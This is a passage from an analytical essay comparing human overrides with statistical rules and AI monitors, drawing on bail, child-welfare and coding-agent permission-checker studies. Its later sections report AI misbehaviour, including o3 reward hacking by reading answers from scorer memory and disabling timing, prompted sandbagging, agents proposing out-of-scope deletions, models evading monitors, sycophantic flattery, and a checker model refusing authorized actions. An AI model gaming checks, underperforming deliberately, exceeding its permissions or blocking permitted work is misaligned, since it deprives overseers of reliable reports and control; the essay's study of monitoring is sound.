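Meehl's best-known example is a professor who goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays. A rule based on past Fridays predicts a visit this week. Someone who learns that the professor has just broken a leg would sensibly predict a night at home instead. The rule still predicts a visit, because broken legs are so rare that nobody included them among its inputs. A broken-leg cue is a rare, decisive fact that a person knows but that is missing from the rule's inputs.

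A broken leg is an unusually good reason to override a rule, because anyone can check it and it keeps nearly everyone at home. Most reasons are weaker, such as a parole officer's sense that a prisoner sounds sincere or a developer's sense that a command looks odd. These impressions may or may not reflect something real, so Meehl proposed counting how often such claims have proved right.

Suppose the rule predicts a visit to the cinema on each of 1,000 Fridays and is right on 900 of them. A friend of the professor overrides it on 40 Fridays:

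| Overrides that prove right | Correct forecasts, rule alone | Correct forecasts, rule with overrides |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 40 | 900 | 868 |
| 16 of 40 | 900 | 892 |
| 20 of 40 | 900 | 900 |
| 36 of 40 | 900 | 932 |

Choosing the 40 Fridays at random would give the top row, on average. If 16 of the 40 overrides are right, the professor stays at home four times as often as usual on the chosen Fridays. The friend therefore has real information, but the overrides still do harm. The friend should lower the forecast for those Fridays from 90% to 60% instead of reversing it, much as the judge in the Brier example should have made a smaller adjustment.

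An override has to be right at least half the time only if both kinds of error are equally harmful. If a missed danger does more harm than a false alarm, a developer who objects to commands that a classifier would allow can be wrong more than half the time and still be worth heeding.

The older studies offer only indirect evidence, because they compared a complete set of expert predictions with a complete set from a formula. A direct test has to look at people who see a score and then depart from it. In the older studies, the experts usually had extra information, and Grove and Meehl think it probably helped them match the formula in the 64 ties in the Grove meta-analysis. If so, the information was useful, but seldom enough for the experts to beat the formula.

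### Judges who overrule a bail score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city in the United States. A bail judge decides whether a defendant goes free until the case ends. By law, these judges may consider only the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. The study calls either outcome misconduct.

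A points score estimates that risk from facts such as age and earlier arrests, and comes with a recommendation to release or detain. The judges went against the recommendation in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the defendants recommended for release and released 54% of those recommended for detention.

It is difficult to count how often these overrides were right, partly because a lenient judge may agree with the score about who is risky but override it because they accept more risk. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the score at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, they compared that judge's decisions with releasing the 80% who had the lowest scores.

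The other difficulty is that a detained defendant cannot miss a court date. Suppose that, of every 100 defendants, judges detained 12 of the 80 with the lowest scores. Nobody knows what those 12 would have done. But the court assigns judges to cases more or less at random within each shift, so different judges see similar defendants, and some release nearly everyone with a low score. For each group of defendants below a given score, the researchers plotted every judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among the people released. They then extended the trend to a release rate of 100% to estimate the misconduct rate if judges detained nobody in the group. The estimate was 13.8% for the defendants whose scores favoured release, and 14.7% for all defendants.

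About 90% of the judges had more misconduct among the people they released than they would have had by following the score at the same release rate. On average, their departures from the score raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. An estimated 69% of the judges did worse than if they had chosen whom to release at random, though that figure is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 points. The version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 reports the same main results.

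A machine-learning model that used the same facts did slightly better than the score, and about 95% of the judges did worse than that model.

A greater concern with violence than with missed court dates does not seem to explain why the judges did worse than the score. The results barely changed when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, or when they counted only new violent offences. The researchers could not rule out that the judges also had aims the law does not allow, such as sparing people with families. But most judges also did worse than the score within each group of defendants the researchers examined, by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge.

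### What set the better judges apart

The other 10% of judges did better than the score. Luck alone doesn't explain the differences between judges, because a judge's results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for noise.

Angelova and colleagues divided the 62 judges into those who very probably did worse than the score and everyone else, to find out what the better judges did differently. On average, the better group had 1.5 points less misconduct than the score, while the other group had 3.5 points more. Some judges in the better group may not have beaten the score, because it includes everyone who was not very probably worse.

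The two groups of judges overrode the score about equally often, at similar levels of risk and for defendants with similar records. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict which group a judge was in. Police work was the only background that did, with former police officers less likely to be in the better group.

The most informative test used the same idea as Goldberg's copies of psychologists. The researchers built a copy of each group of judges, a model that predicted the group's decisions from the same facts the score uses. The two copies performed almost identically, and both were slightly worse than the score. The better judges outperformed their copy, so they must have been using something that those facts did not contain. The other judges did worse than their copy, so whatever else they considered was making their decisions worse.

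Some of the differences are visible in the records. The weaker judges were less willing than the better judges to release people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicts misconduct well. They were more willing to release people whose files included an aggravating factor, such as a threat to a victim, although this does predict misconduct. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial, they also detained more low-risk defendants in later, unrelated cases, with no detectable effect on misconduct.

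The judges' own accounts fit this pattern. In a survey about setting money bail, the weaker judges gave much more importance to demographic factors such as race, while the better judges gave more to mental health, drug use and financial resources. All this evidence about reasons is only suggestive, because nobody assigned judges to use particular kinds of information.

The score may not match the better judges even if it includes the written facts it now ignores. When the researchers built copies that also used those facts, predictable use of all this information explained only about 0.1 of the better judges' 1.5-point advantage. The estimate is imprecise, but it suggests that these judges' skill lay in recognising when a detail mattered, which a simple list of extra inputs would not capture.

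The bail judges also had little opportunity to learn anything new. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted under five minutes, and they typically asked no questions. Their results are strong evidence against letting people overrule a score after reading roughly the same file it was based on, but weaker evidence about someone with firsthand knowledge of the case.

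The studies of other professions that Angelova and colleagues review also give mixed results. Hiring managers who often overrode a test-based recommendation hired worse employees. When doctors departed from guidelines for treating an irregular heartbeat, measurable differences between patients usually did not justify the decision. But doctors and their close relatives follow medication guidelines less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more. Radiologists who received an algorithm's predictions became more accurate on average only when they also received contextual information about the patient.

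### Call workers and a faulty risk score

People have more to contribute when the score is faulty. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provided an accidental test. In August 2016, its child-welfare hotline introduced a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20 for the risk that the children will later be reported again or taken into care. A worker then decides whether to send someone to investigate, which is known as "screening in" the call. For the highest risks of placement in care, the tool labels the investigation mandatory, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline it.

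After the launch, the county discovered that the tool had been miscalculating some of its inputs. Many of the errors came from database queries that wrongly returned zero, so part of a family's history could be left out of the calculation. The county later calculated the correct scores, which allowed researchers to compare them with the scores workers had seen.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that workers followed wrong scores less often than correct ones. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60% when the correct score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. They screened in 66% of all calls labelled mandatory, but 57% of those labelled so by mistake.

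The displayed score was usually equal or close to the correct one, and on average it was about one point too low. A few errors were much larger. But even when the fault had lowered the placement score by more than 12 points, workers screened in calls that should have been labelled mandatory about as often as calls that the tool had correctly labelled mandatory.

The workers had heard the caller's account and could look up the family in the county's records, where the information was still correct. The tool showed them only a score, not the inputs behind it. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that listing the inputs might have exposed the fault, but might also have discouraged workers from looking at the original records.

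The tool did influence the workers' decisions. Before the launch, they screened in 58% of the calls that would have counted as mandatory, and afterwards they screened in 71%. Investigating more of the calls that were riskier than the score indicated would not show this by itself, because someone who had never seen the score would have done the same. The workers seem to have combined the score with their own view of the case, which limited the damage when the score was wrong.

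According to *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022), the workers did this without knowing about the fault, which lasted until February 2019, two and a half years after the launch. People can correct many individual errors without recognising that the errors have a common cause. Someone who compared the tool's inputs with the database every week would probably have found the fault much sooner.

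Cheng and Chouldechova analysed 14,475 calls, controlling for the type of allegation, the family, the month and the supervisor. Calls with a score that was too low were 12 percentage points more likely to be investigated than calls where the same score was correct. Calls with a score that was too high were less likely to be investigated, but by less than 4 points. One reason may be that workers would rather investigate a safe family than miss a child in danger. It may also be easier to find an alarming record that the score doesn't reflect than to notice that nothing in the records justifies a high score.

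Experience made no detectable difference to these corrections. De-Arteaga and colleagues had wondered whether workers did so well because they had learned the job before the tool existed. Cheng and Chouldechova compared 11 such workers with 16 who started after the launch and 49 temporary staff. For calls without the mandatory label, all three groups investigated 14 to 15 points more often when the score was too low, although the newer workers' decisions followed the score somewhat more closely overall. This is mildly reassuring evidence that people trained alongside a monitor can still tell when it fails, but the data cover only the first two years.

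The comparison with the bail study is imperfect because Angelova and colleagues judged decisions by what defendants went on to do, while the Allegheny studies mostly judged them by the tool's own corrected score. The Allegheny studies therefore show that call workers recovered information the tool should have had, but not that they could have improved on a working tool. The best evidence that their corrections were right is that, among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, more than half of those whose score was too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the rest. But another person decided whether to provide those services, so receiving them is not a record of harm to a child.

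People do not always catch a failing algorithm. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites work by Sele and Chugunova in which human monitors were less likely to step in when the recommendations were least accurate. The Allegheny workers had a separate source of information and time to use it, since a call took 25 to 35 minutes. A developer who sees only a classifier's output and the log it was based on has very little information to correct it with.

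A plausible reason for an override is not enough either. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions in Douglas County, Colorado. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but disregarded those in the middle. When they disagreed with a score, they said that the algorithm gave too much weight to the past and did not account for context. They may have been right, but most of the bail judges could have said the same, and Meehl's count is still the only way to tell whether such overrides are right.

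### Rules that nobody gave the checker

For coding agents, the missing information is often a rule about what the user permits. In the study of permission checkers by Yang and colleagues, published in November 2026, Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code each worked through 128 jobs such as restarting services and deleting old branches. The researchers had a list of what the agent was allowed to change in each job. They recorded every action that went to the product's checker and whether the checker approved it:

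| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-scope actions approved | 13 of 24 (54%) | 78 of 84 (93%) | 28 of 35 (80%) |
| Authorized actions blocked | 19 of 52 (37%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

The checkers hardly distinguished out-of-scope actions from authorized ones. Claude Code's checker blocked 46% of the out-of-scope actions and 37% of the authorized ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Codex's checker blocked a slightly smaller share of the out-of-scope actions than of the authorized ones.

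In one job, a user asked the agent to delete the stale files from a series of experiments but did not say whose. The agent proposed deleting a colleague's files as well, and the checker approved. According to the answer key, the agent was allowed to delete only the user's own files. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that, like this one, appeared in neither the request nor the output of the agent's tools.

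Calling these approvals errors of judgment is a little unfair, since no one could have deduced the rule from the request. They are still failures, because the agent went beyond what its user had authorized. A member of the team might have known the rule, just as the professor's friend knew about the leg.

A stronger model does not make up for the missing rule. Yang and colleagues sent the same recorded actions to a stronger model from each developer. Codex's misses rose from 77 to 82 of 84, and Qwen Code's from 25 to 26 of 35. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 to 1 of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to answer in the second stage of the check, and the product treats a refusal as a block. Claude Code's false blocks on a separate set of 224 authorized actions rose from 23 to 134.

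More information about the files and jobs did not help much either. Nine models given a common set of instructions missed 58% of the out-of-scope actions on average. When they were also given the output of the agent's tools and details such as each item's owner, they missed 59%. The fact that a file belongs to a colleague is useful only if the checker has also been told that colleagues' files are off limits.

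The researchers then added one sentence to each request stating its limits, for example that the agent could delete only files in the development environment that belonged to Alex and to a particular component. The checkers judged the same actions again:

| | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
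| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Both kinds of error fell, which a change of threshold alone would not achieve. (The figures for the original requests differ from those in the earlier table because the checkers did not always give the same answer twice. Three rounds on the same 24 Claude Code actions produced 13, 10 and 16 misses, so this checker was not mechanical in Grove and Meehl's sense.)

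The extra details helped once the limits were explicit. In the test with common instructions, stating the limits cut misses from 58% to 9%, and adding the tools' output and the items' details cut them to 1%. The improvement was greatest for commands that cancel a job by its number, because the number doesn't show whose job it is. Some errors had another cause. In one round, Codex's checker approved 16 actions that it had rated as poorly authorized, usually on the grounds that they were small or easy to reverse.

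The agents benefited even more than the checkers when someone who knew the rule stated the limits in a sentence. When the agents repeated all the jobs with that sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs, so the failures that the checkers had been so poor at catching did not occur. Claude Code left everything in the correct final state in 94% of its jobs, up from 25%, and Codex in 99%, up from 34%.

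These are best-case figures. The researchers took the limits from the answer key, so they were complete and correct, whereas a real user may forget a rule or state it badly. The benchmark also uses deliberately vague requests, and ordinary requests may be clearer. When the user named the exact item to change, Claude Code and Codex never proposed an out-of-scope action. With the vaguest wording, Claude Code did so in 31% of jobs and Codex in 75%.

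### Informing a monitor and overruling it

The rule in Meehl's example had no input for a broken leg, so someone who knew about the leg could use that knowledge only by overruling the rule. A checker built on a language model can accept any written fact as input. The developer who knows that a colleague still needs a branch can say so before the agent starts, and the checker can then consider that fact when it checks each command.

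This works only if the checker uses what it receives. Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Operation, Different Permission* with 50 scenarios, varying only the evidence of permission within each one and keeping the proposed action the same. A refund, for instance, might be allowed while an employee has authority to approve it and forbidden once a manager withdraws that authority. Each scenario had two permitted versions and two forbidden ones, so a checker that always gave the same answer would be right half the time.

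Jing and colleagues tested eight checkers, two of which judged all 160 test cases correctly. Most of the others both allowed forbidden actions and rejected permitted ones, and one that screens only for harmful content allowed 72 of the 80 forbidden actions. The correct answers came from three security experts, who at first disagreed on 14 of the full set of 200 cases. The best checkers were therefore about as reliable as specialists when given all the evidence, as we would expect from the first premise.

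People thus seem to add more by supplying missing facts and rules in advance than by overruling a score afterwards. An override depends on someone paying attention at the right moment, and Anthropic's testers rarely were. It also corrects only one decision, while a written rule applies to all later ones. A person who states a fact also doesn't have to decide how much it should count, which most of the bail judges got wrong.

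Advance instructions have to be specific, though. The general rules that people set in Yan's experiment were mostly "ask", which returns the decision to the person without giving the assistant any information about what the person wants. An instruction like "delete only my own files" lets the assistant decide without prompting the person again, unlike "ask before deleting".

Few users will think of every relevant rule before the work begins. Some will remember one only when they see what the agent plans to do, which may be one reason Claude Code users reject 39% of its plans. An agent could also ask when the limits are unclear. Yang and colleagues recommend this, but they did not measure how often agents would need to ask or how much asking would slow them down. If the questions came as often as permission prompts do now, users would probably answer them with as little thought.

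Overrides will still be necessary for facts that nobody could supply in time. When a user overrules a block, the company can measure how well the override worked, because the action runs and its effects become visible. When a user stops an action that the checker had allowed, the outcome stays unknown, as it did for the detained defendants. The company could at least ask for a reason each time and have someone check it. "My colleague is using that branch" is as easy to verify as a broken leg, and a confirmed reason can go into the project's standing instructions. "It looked wrong" is much harder to check, and a user who often gives that reason needs a good record to justify it.

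## Failures that are rare, new or wrongly labelled

The second premise is that predicting AI failures is the kind of problem where statistical rules outperform human judgment. Monitoring an agent easily meets some of the conditions Recht lists, since the agent's commands are machine-readable and a company can judge a monitor by its average results. But a statistical rule also needs reliable records of past failures, a fixed list of outcomes, and a future that resembles the past.

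### Too few real failures

*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives a rule of thumb that testing a risk score properly takes at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome. If 1 action in 1,000 is dangerous, a company would have to label 100,000 to 200,000 randomly chosen actions to collect that many. Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real overreaching actions.

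Developers therefore search for failures where they expect them, or produce their own. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, did both for MALT, a set of 10,919 records of agents working on software and research tasks. Its reviewers confirmed 103 unprompted cases of reward hacking, in which a model gets round the rules of a task instead of doing it. METR also searched existing runs for sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly, but found none. It therefore mostly instructed a model to sandbag, and collected about 1,500 runs this way. The model's reasoning often mentioned the instruction, so METR used a second model to edit those mentions out.

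The best monitors reached an AUROC of 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, they caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs. METR warns that the prompted examples are often obvious and that a high score on MALT is not enough to show that a monitor would detect real dangers. The natural examples probably under-represent quiet cheating, because METR found them partly by looking for odd scores and for words such as "cheating" and "hack".

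Some labels are also wrong. MALT includes 8,229 runs that METR presumed harmless without a full review, and METR estimates that 6% of these labels are mistaken. That would be about 490 runs, compared with fewer than 190 natural examples of bad behaviour in the set. METR tested its monitors only on reviewed runs, but a developer who trained a monitor on the whole set would teach it to pass hundreds of runs it should flag.

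### What a monitor learns from invented failures

In October 2026, Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined benchmarks that ask which step made an agent fail. This is explanation rather than prediction, but the benchmarks have the same shortage of real failures. One of them, AFTraj, mixes failures that agents made on their own with injected errors, which researchers planted. Xu and Gao compared two simple classifiers on 468 failures from it. One read the words of each turn, and the other had only structural facts such as the turn's position and length. The table shows how often each picked the right turn:

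| | 148 injected errors | 320 natural failures |
|---|---|---|
| Words of the turn | 64.2% | 58.1% |
| Structure only | 44.6% | 63.1% |

Reading the words helped a lot with injected errors and not at all with natural ones. The injected errors therefore seem to contain wording that reveals them, perhaps because the injection left traces or because these errors are unusually obvious.

A published score then depends on how many of the test's failures are injected. In AFTraj's official test, 108 of the 163 failures are. A method follows each run turn by turn, and succeeds if its first alarm comes at the turn with the error:

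| | Injected | Natural | Published mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on a small open model | 77.8% | 30.9% | 62.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, instructions only | 63.9% | 54.5% | 60.7% |
| GPT-4.1, instructions only | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
| Classifier reading one turn's words | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |

A company's own agents make only natural errors, so the middle column is the most relevant to it. The probe comes first on the published mix but is far behind both language models on natural failures. It would lose first place if injected errors made up less than 63% of the test. Part of the probe's gap between injected and natural failures may come from the subject matter, because all the coding failures in the test are injected. Among the 68 failures on non-coding agent tasks, the gap shrinks from 47 points to 8.5, which could be chance. The comparison of words and structure avoids this problem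 because all 468 of its failures come from non-coding agent tasks.

Models trained on planted errors can learn to detect signs of the planting instead of the errors themselves. In another benchmark, the planting procedure left no written reasoning after the faulty step, so the faulty step was the last one with any reasoning in 310 of 311 runs. Small models trained on these labels found the error almost every time, while GPT-4.1, which had only instructions, found it 59% of the time. Xu and Gao then added plausible reasoning after the faulty step. The trained models' accuracy fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while that of GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5 fell by at most 9.

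A trained monitor's score on invented failures is therefore best read as an upper limit on its score for natural ones, unless its developer reports both. For a monitor that works from instructions, the score on invented failures could be too high or too low, since GPT-4.1 did slightly better on AFTraj's natural failures than on invented ones. The same uncertainty applies to OpenAI's test of its reviewer on synthetic actions.

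### Rules that go stale

Medical scores show that a rule's risk estimates usually become less accurate if nobody updates it. EuroSCORE predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of its predictions for 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. The average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while the actual death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. By the end, the predicted risk was 2.7 times the actual death rate. The score's AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 throughout, so it still ranked patients about as well as before. Anaesthesia and surgery had improved, and surgeons may have become more willing to operate on high-risk patients.

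Newer systems deteriorate in a similar order. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four hospital AI systems that stayed unchanged for 18 to 24 months. One predicted which patients would need intensive care. Its AUROC fell only from 0.82 to 0.81 in the first six months and later to 0.78, while its calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88 and then to 0.71. A slope of 1 means that the predicted risks are spread out correctly, and a lower slope means that they are too extreme. The decline was more closely associated with missing and late data than with changes in the patients. *Temporal quality degradation in AI models* (Vela, Sharp and colleagues, 2022) avoided data with abrupt changes, yet 91% of its 128 combinations of model and data set got worse with age.

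Some of this damage is easy to repair. *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality* (2026) distinguishes level drift, which can be corrected by resetting the baseline risk, from structural drift, in which the weights themselves are out of date. *Emerging algorithmic bias* describes three surgical risk models that researchers updated repeatedly between 2014 and 2023. The updates restored calibration and accuracy for hospital readmission, but only stabilised calibration for death and pneumonia.

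AI monitors face more sudden changes, because developers replace or retrain the systems being monitored. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) fitted probes to two open models, then changed the models without refitting the probes. Compressing a model so that it needs fewer computing resources reduced the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of tests. Further training reduced it by that much in 43% to 54% of tests. Probes for personal data were the most fragile, and probes for refusals were the least.

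New probes fitted to the updated models recovered nearly all of the loss, so the information was usually still there in a different form. Duan also found a repair that needs no labels. A developer runs the old and new models on the same prompts, fits a transformation that approximates the old activations from the new ones, and applies the old probe to the result. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, although a case counted as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUROC.

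However, a probe can keep a good AUROC while its false-alarm rate changes sharply. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts and then updated the model. Across 18 comparisons, the AUROC never changed by more than 0.006, but the false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, so a service with 100,000 harmless prompts would go from about 1,000 false alarms to about 15,000. Duan's criteria, which use only the AUROC, flagged none of the 18.

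The developer can correct the false-alarm rate by keeping a set of harmless prompts, scoring them with the new model and moving the threshold until the probe flags 1% of them again. In the nine comparisons of the study's first phase, this brought the average rate back to within 4% of its target. The method requires no new examples of harm, but without them the developer can't tell how many harmful prompts the probe now misses.

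### Failures that nobody had listed

Designers build monitors to detect the failures they have in mind. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the company's automatic evaluations had generally looked good, and that users in a small trial seemed to like the model. None of the evaluations required for a release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. Three days later it began withdrawing the update, and then adding tests for sycophancy to its release process.

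The testers had noticed something that the automatic checks had no category for. But the testers didn't identify it as sycophancy, and some were more worried about changes in tone and style. The trial users were also people, and they were part of the reason OpenAI went ahead.

METR's human reviewers also found new categories of behaviour while reading transcripts for MALT. They were looking for reward hacking and sandbagging, but noticed that some models had written known answers directly into their code and some had remarked that they were probably being tested. The reviewers labelled these behaviours too, and anyone can now use the labels to test an automatic monitor.

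Reward hacking was an old idea, but particular tricks still surprised people. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a task in which OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program. The model instead found the correct answer in the scoring system's memory, returned it, and disabled the timing. METR found cases like this by inspecting runs with impossibly high scores. It then read every run on those tasks and found many more attempts, which the first search had missed because most failed attempts had not produced high scores. Within months, *EvilGenie* (2025) introduced a benchmark for reward hacking with three automatic checks: hidden tests, a language model as judge, and a detector for edited test files. The judge worked very well in unambiguous cases.

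Someone still has to judge the ambiguous cases. In one of METR's tasks, agents often wrote code to read an answer file that did not exist. METR decided to count this as reward hacking, though it admitted that the behaviour was not clearly cheating.

Programs can also discover failures. *ProbeLLM* (2026) is an automatic tool that groups a model's failed questions by topic and compares them across model generations. It found a cluster of GPT-5.2 failures in one narrow area of spectroscopy. This was a familiar kind of failure in a new area, whereas the MALT reviewers decided that a kind of behaviour deserved a name.

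A monitor could instead flag anything unfamiliar. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues give the example of a dog crossing in front of a car whose vision system has no category for dogs. But they point out that unusual inputs can be safe and familiar ones dangerous, so detecting novelty is a poor substitute for predicting failure.

The monitored system may also change its behaviour in response to the monitor, for instance by learning to cheat in ways the monitor does not catch.

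### Human judgment goes stale too

The second premise is therefore sound for failures that are common and already defined, provided that the system changes slowly or the developer keeps the monitor up to date. In other cases it is doubtful. But the same problems also impair human judgment, in some respects more severely, so this doubt alone is not an argument for human monitors.

Rare failures are harder for one person to learn from than for a company, because the company sees more of them. If 10,000 developers at a company each get one dangerous prompt every ten working days, the company gets 1,000 a day. It will identify only some of them, but its monitor can learn from every one it identifies, while each developer learns only from their own. People also disagree about labels. Van Calster and colleagues cite a test in which seven expert radiologists looked for pneumonia in 100 chest X-rays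 and all agreed on only 52.

Model updates mislead people as well. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) studied questions that an old model got right and its successor got wrong. One version of Alibaba's Qwen correctly named the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, and the next one chose the howler monkey. A user who had learned to trust the old model on such questions would have no reason to start checking. Statistical monitors have trouble here too, because no signal was best for every update. The new model's confidence was the best warning on multiple-choice questions and simpler maths, but on harder maths and code, comparing the two models' probabilities often helped.

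A person's threshold can also move much faster than a probe's. Anthropic's testers blocked a much smaller share of dangerous commands after 50 prompts than at the start, though the model hadn't changed. A developer can correct a probe in minutes with stored prompts, but nobody has an equally quick way to restore a tired reviewer's threshold.

The strongest reason to keep people is that they can notice a failure nobody has described. But the comparison should include language models given broad instructions, which do not depend on labelled examples. METR found reward hacking using a monitor that it had simply told to look for cheating and unintended ways to get a high score.

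### Measuring which side suffers more

To settle the question for its own system, a monitoring team could have people and the monitor judge the same recent actions separately. Investigators would later establish which actions were failures, running the blocked ones in a disposable copy of the project. The team should also include some old cases with known outcomes, without telling the reviewers which they are. A reviewer or monitor that does worse than before on the old cases has itself changed, whereas a drop only on the new cases probably means that the failures have changed.

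Suppose the team does this before and after a model update, and values preventing one failure as much as avoiding 50 false alarms. These invented figures are for 100,000 actions, of which 100 are dangerous:

| | Failures missed | False alarms | Total cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor, before the update | 17 | 400 | 1,250 |
| Monitor, after the update | 25 | 6,000 | 7,250 |
| Monitor, after resetting its threshold | 30 | 400 | 1,900 |
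| People, before the update | 40 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| People, after the update | 45 | 3,000 | 5,250 |

The update worsens the monitor's predictions far more than the people's, so for a while the people are the better choice. After a minor repair, the monitor is better again. The team should therefore compare the two after each has had its usual maintenance, which for people might mean shorter sessions or new training.

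Investigating 100,000 actions would be expensive, but comparing people with the monitor only requires investigating the actions they disagreed on, because both get the same result on the rest. Before the update in this example, people flag 3,060 actions and the monitor flags 483, so they disagree on at most about 3,500. Investigating a smaller sample of the actions both approved would give some idea of the failures both miss.

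Outcomes may take a long time to arrive. In Kopanitsa's hospital systems, the delay ranged from a day to eight weeks, and missing or late inputs often gave an earlier warning. For a similar early warning, the team could track the share of stored harmless prompts that an agent's monitor flags and how long people spend on each prompt.

New kinds of failure are harder to count, but comparing the results of two search methods can give a rough idea of how many were missed. METR tried this on one set of runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Inspecting unusually high scores uncovered three real cases of reward hacking, and the monitor found four, two of which were among those three. If the methods were independent, this overlap would suggest that the monitor finds about two thirds of all cases. Its four cases would then imply a total of six, one more than the five METR found. The numbers are too small to rely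 on, and the estimate is probably too low, because both methods easily find blatant cheating.

The team should also record people's vague suspicions, including those that come to nothing. OpenAI's testers were right to suspect that something was wrong with the April update to GPT-4o. But OpenAI had released other major updates to the model in the previous year, and it has not said how often testers had similar suspicions about those. Without that count, nobody can tell how much weight to give the next suspicion.

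## Using scores to decide which cases a person reviews

Even if a company's monitor is more accurate on average than its reviewers, the company can use the monitor's scores to decide only the clear cases and send the rest to a person. The first premise is about accuracy over all cases, so people could still do better than the monitor on the few where its scores are inconclusive.

### Abstention and deferral

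A system abstains when it gives no answer because its confidence is too low. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) traces research on the trade-off between errors and abstentions to a 1970 paper by Chow. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for abstaining. If the system's best answer has a probability p of being right, the average penalty for giving it is 1 − p, so the system should abstain when p is below 1 − c. With c = 0.2, it abstains when its best answer has less than an 80% chance of being right.

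This rule applies the same penalty to every abstention. When a person takes over, the right penalty also depends on how likely that person is to get the case right. *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification* (2025) describes learning to defer, which accounts for this by training the system on past cases that include experts' predictions as well as the right answers.

Let h be the reviewer's chance of being right on a case, L the cost of an error and r the cost of a review. Keeping the case costs (1 − p)L on average, and sending it on costs r + (1 − h)L. Sending it on is cheaper when

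h − p > r/L

If a review costs a twentieth as much as an error, it is worth doing only when the reviewer's chance of being right on that case is more than five percentage points higher than the system's.

A simpler method is to set one threshold and send on every case where the monitor's confidence is below it. If d is the share of cases sent on, overall accuracy is (1 − d) times the monitor's accuracy on the cases it keeps, plus d times the reviewers' accuracy on the others. Take a monitor that gets 900 of 1,000 cases right and sends on the 200 it is least sure about. Two teams of reviewers are each right on 800 of the 1,000:

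| Who decides | Right on the 800 clear cases | Right on the 200 uncertain cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor alone | 780 | 120 | 900 |
| Team A alone | 650 | 150 | 800 |
| Team B alone | 700 | 100 | 800 |
| Monitor, then team A | 780 | 150 | 930 |
| Monitor, then team B | 780 | 100 | 880 |

Deferring to team A prevents 30 errors but takes 200 reviews, so it is worthwhile if preventing one error justifies more than about seven reviews. Team B has the same overall accuracy but also does poorly on the cases where the monitor is uncertain, so deferring to it adds 20 errors. A company can tell the teams apart only by testing them on those cases. Neither team can correct the 20 errors the monitor makes with high confidence, because people review only the uncertain cases.

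### Whether people do better on the uncertain cases

In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind found reviewers like team A. They tested deferral on 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, some of them inaccurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, with confidence measured as the share of valid judgments that agreed. The fact-checker was right on 87.7% of the sentences, compared with 80.6% for the majority vote of several online workers. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, the fact-checker was right 60.5% of the time and the workers' majority vote 71.3%. Letting the workers decide those sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

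The improvement, about 30 more right answers, took a lot of work. Workers gave around 1,500 ratings, an average of 5.5 per sentence, which at their usual pace is about two hours of work for each extra right answer. The researchers also picked the threshold that did best on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be slightly smaller on new ones.

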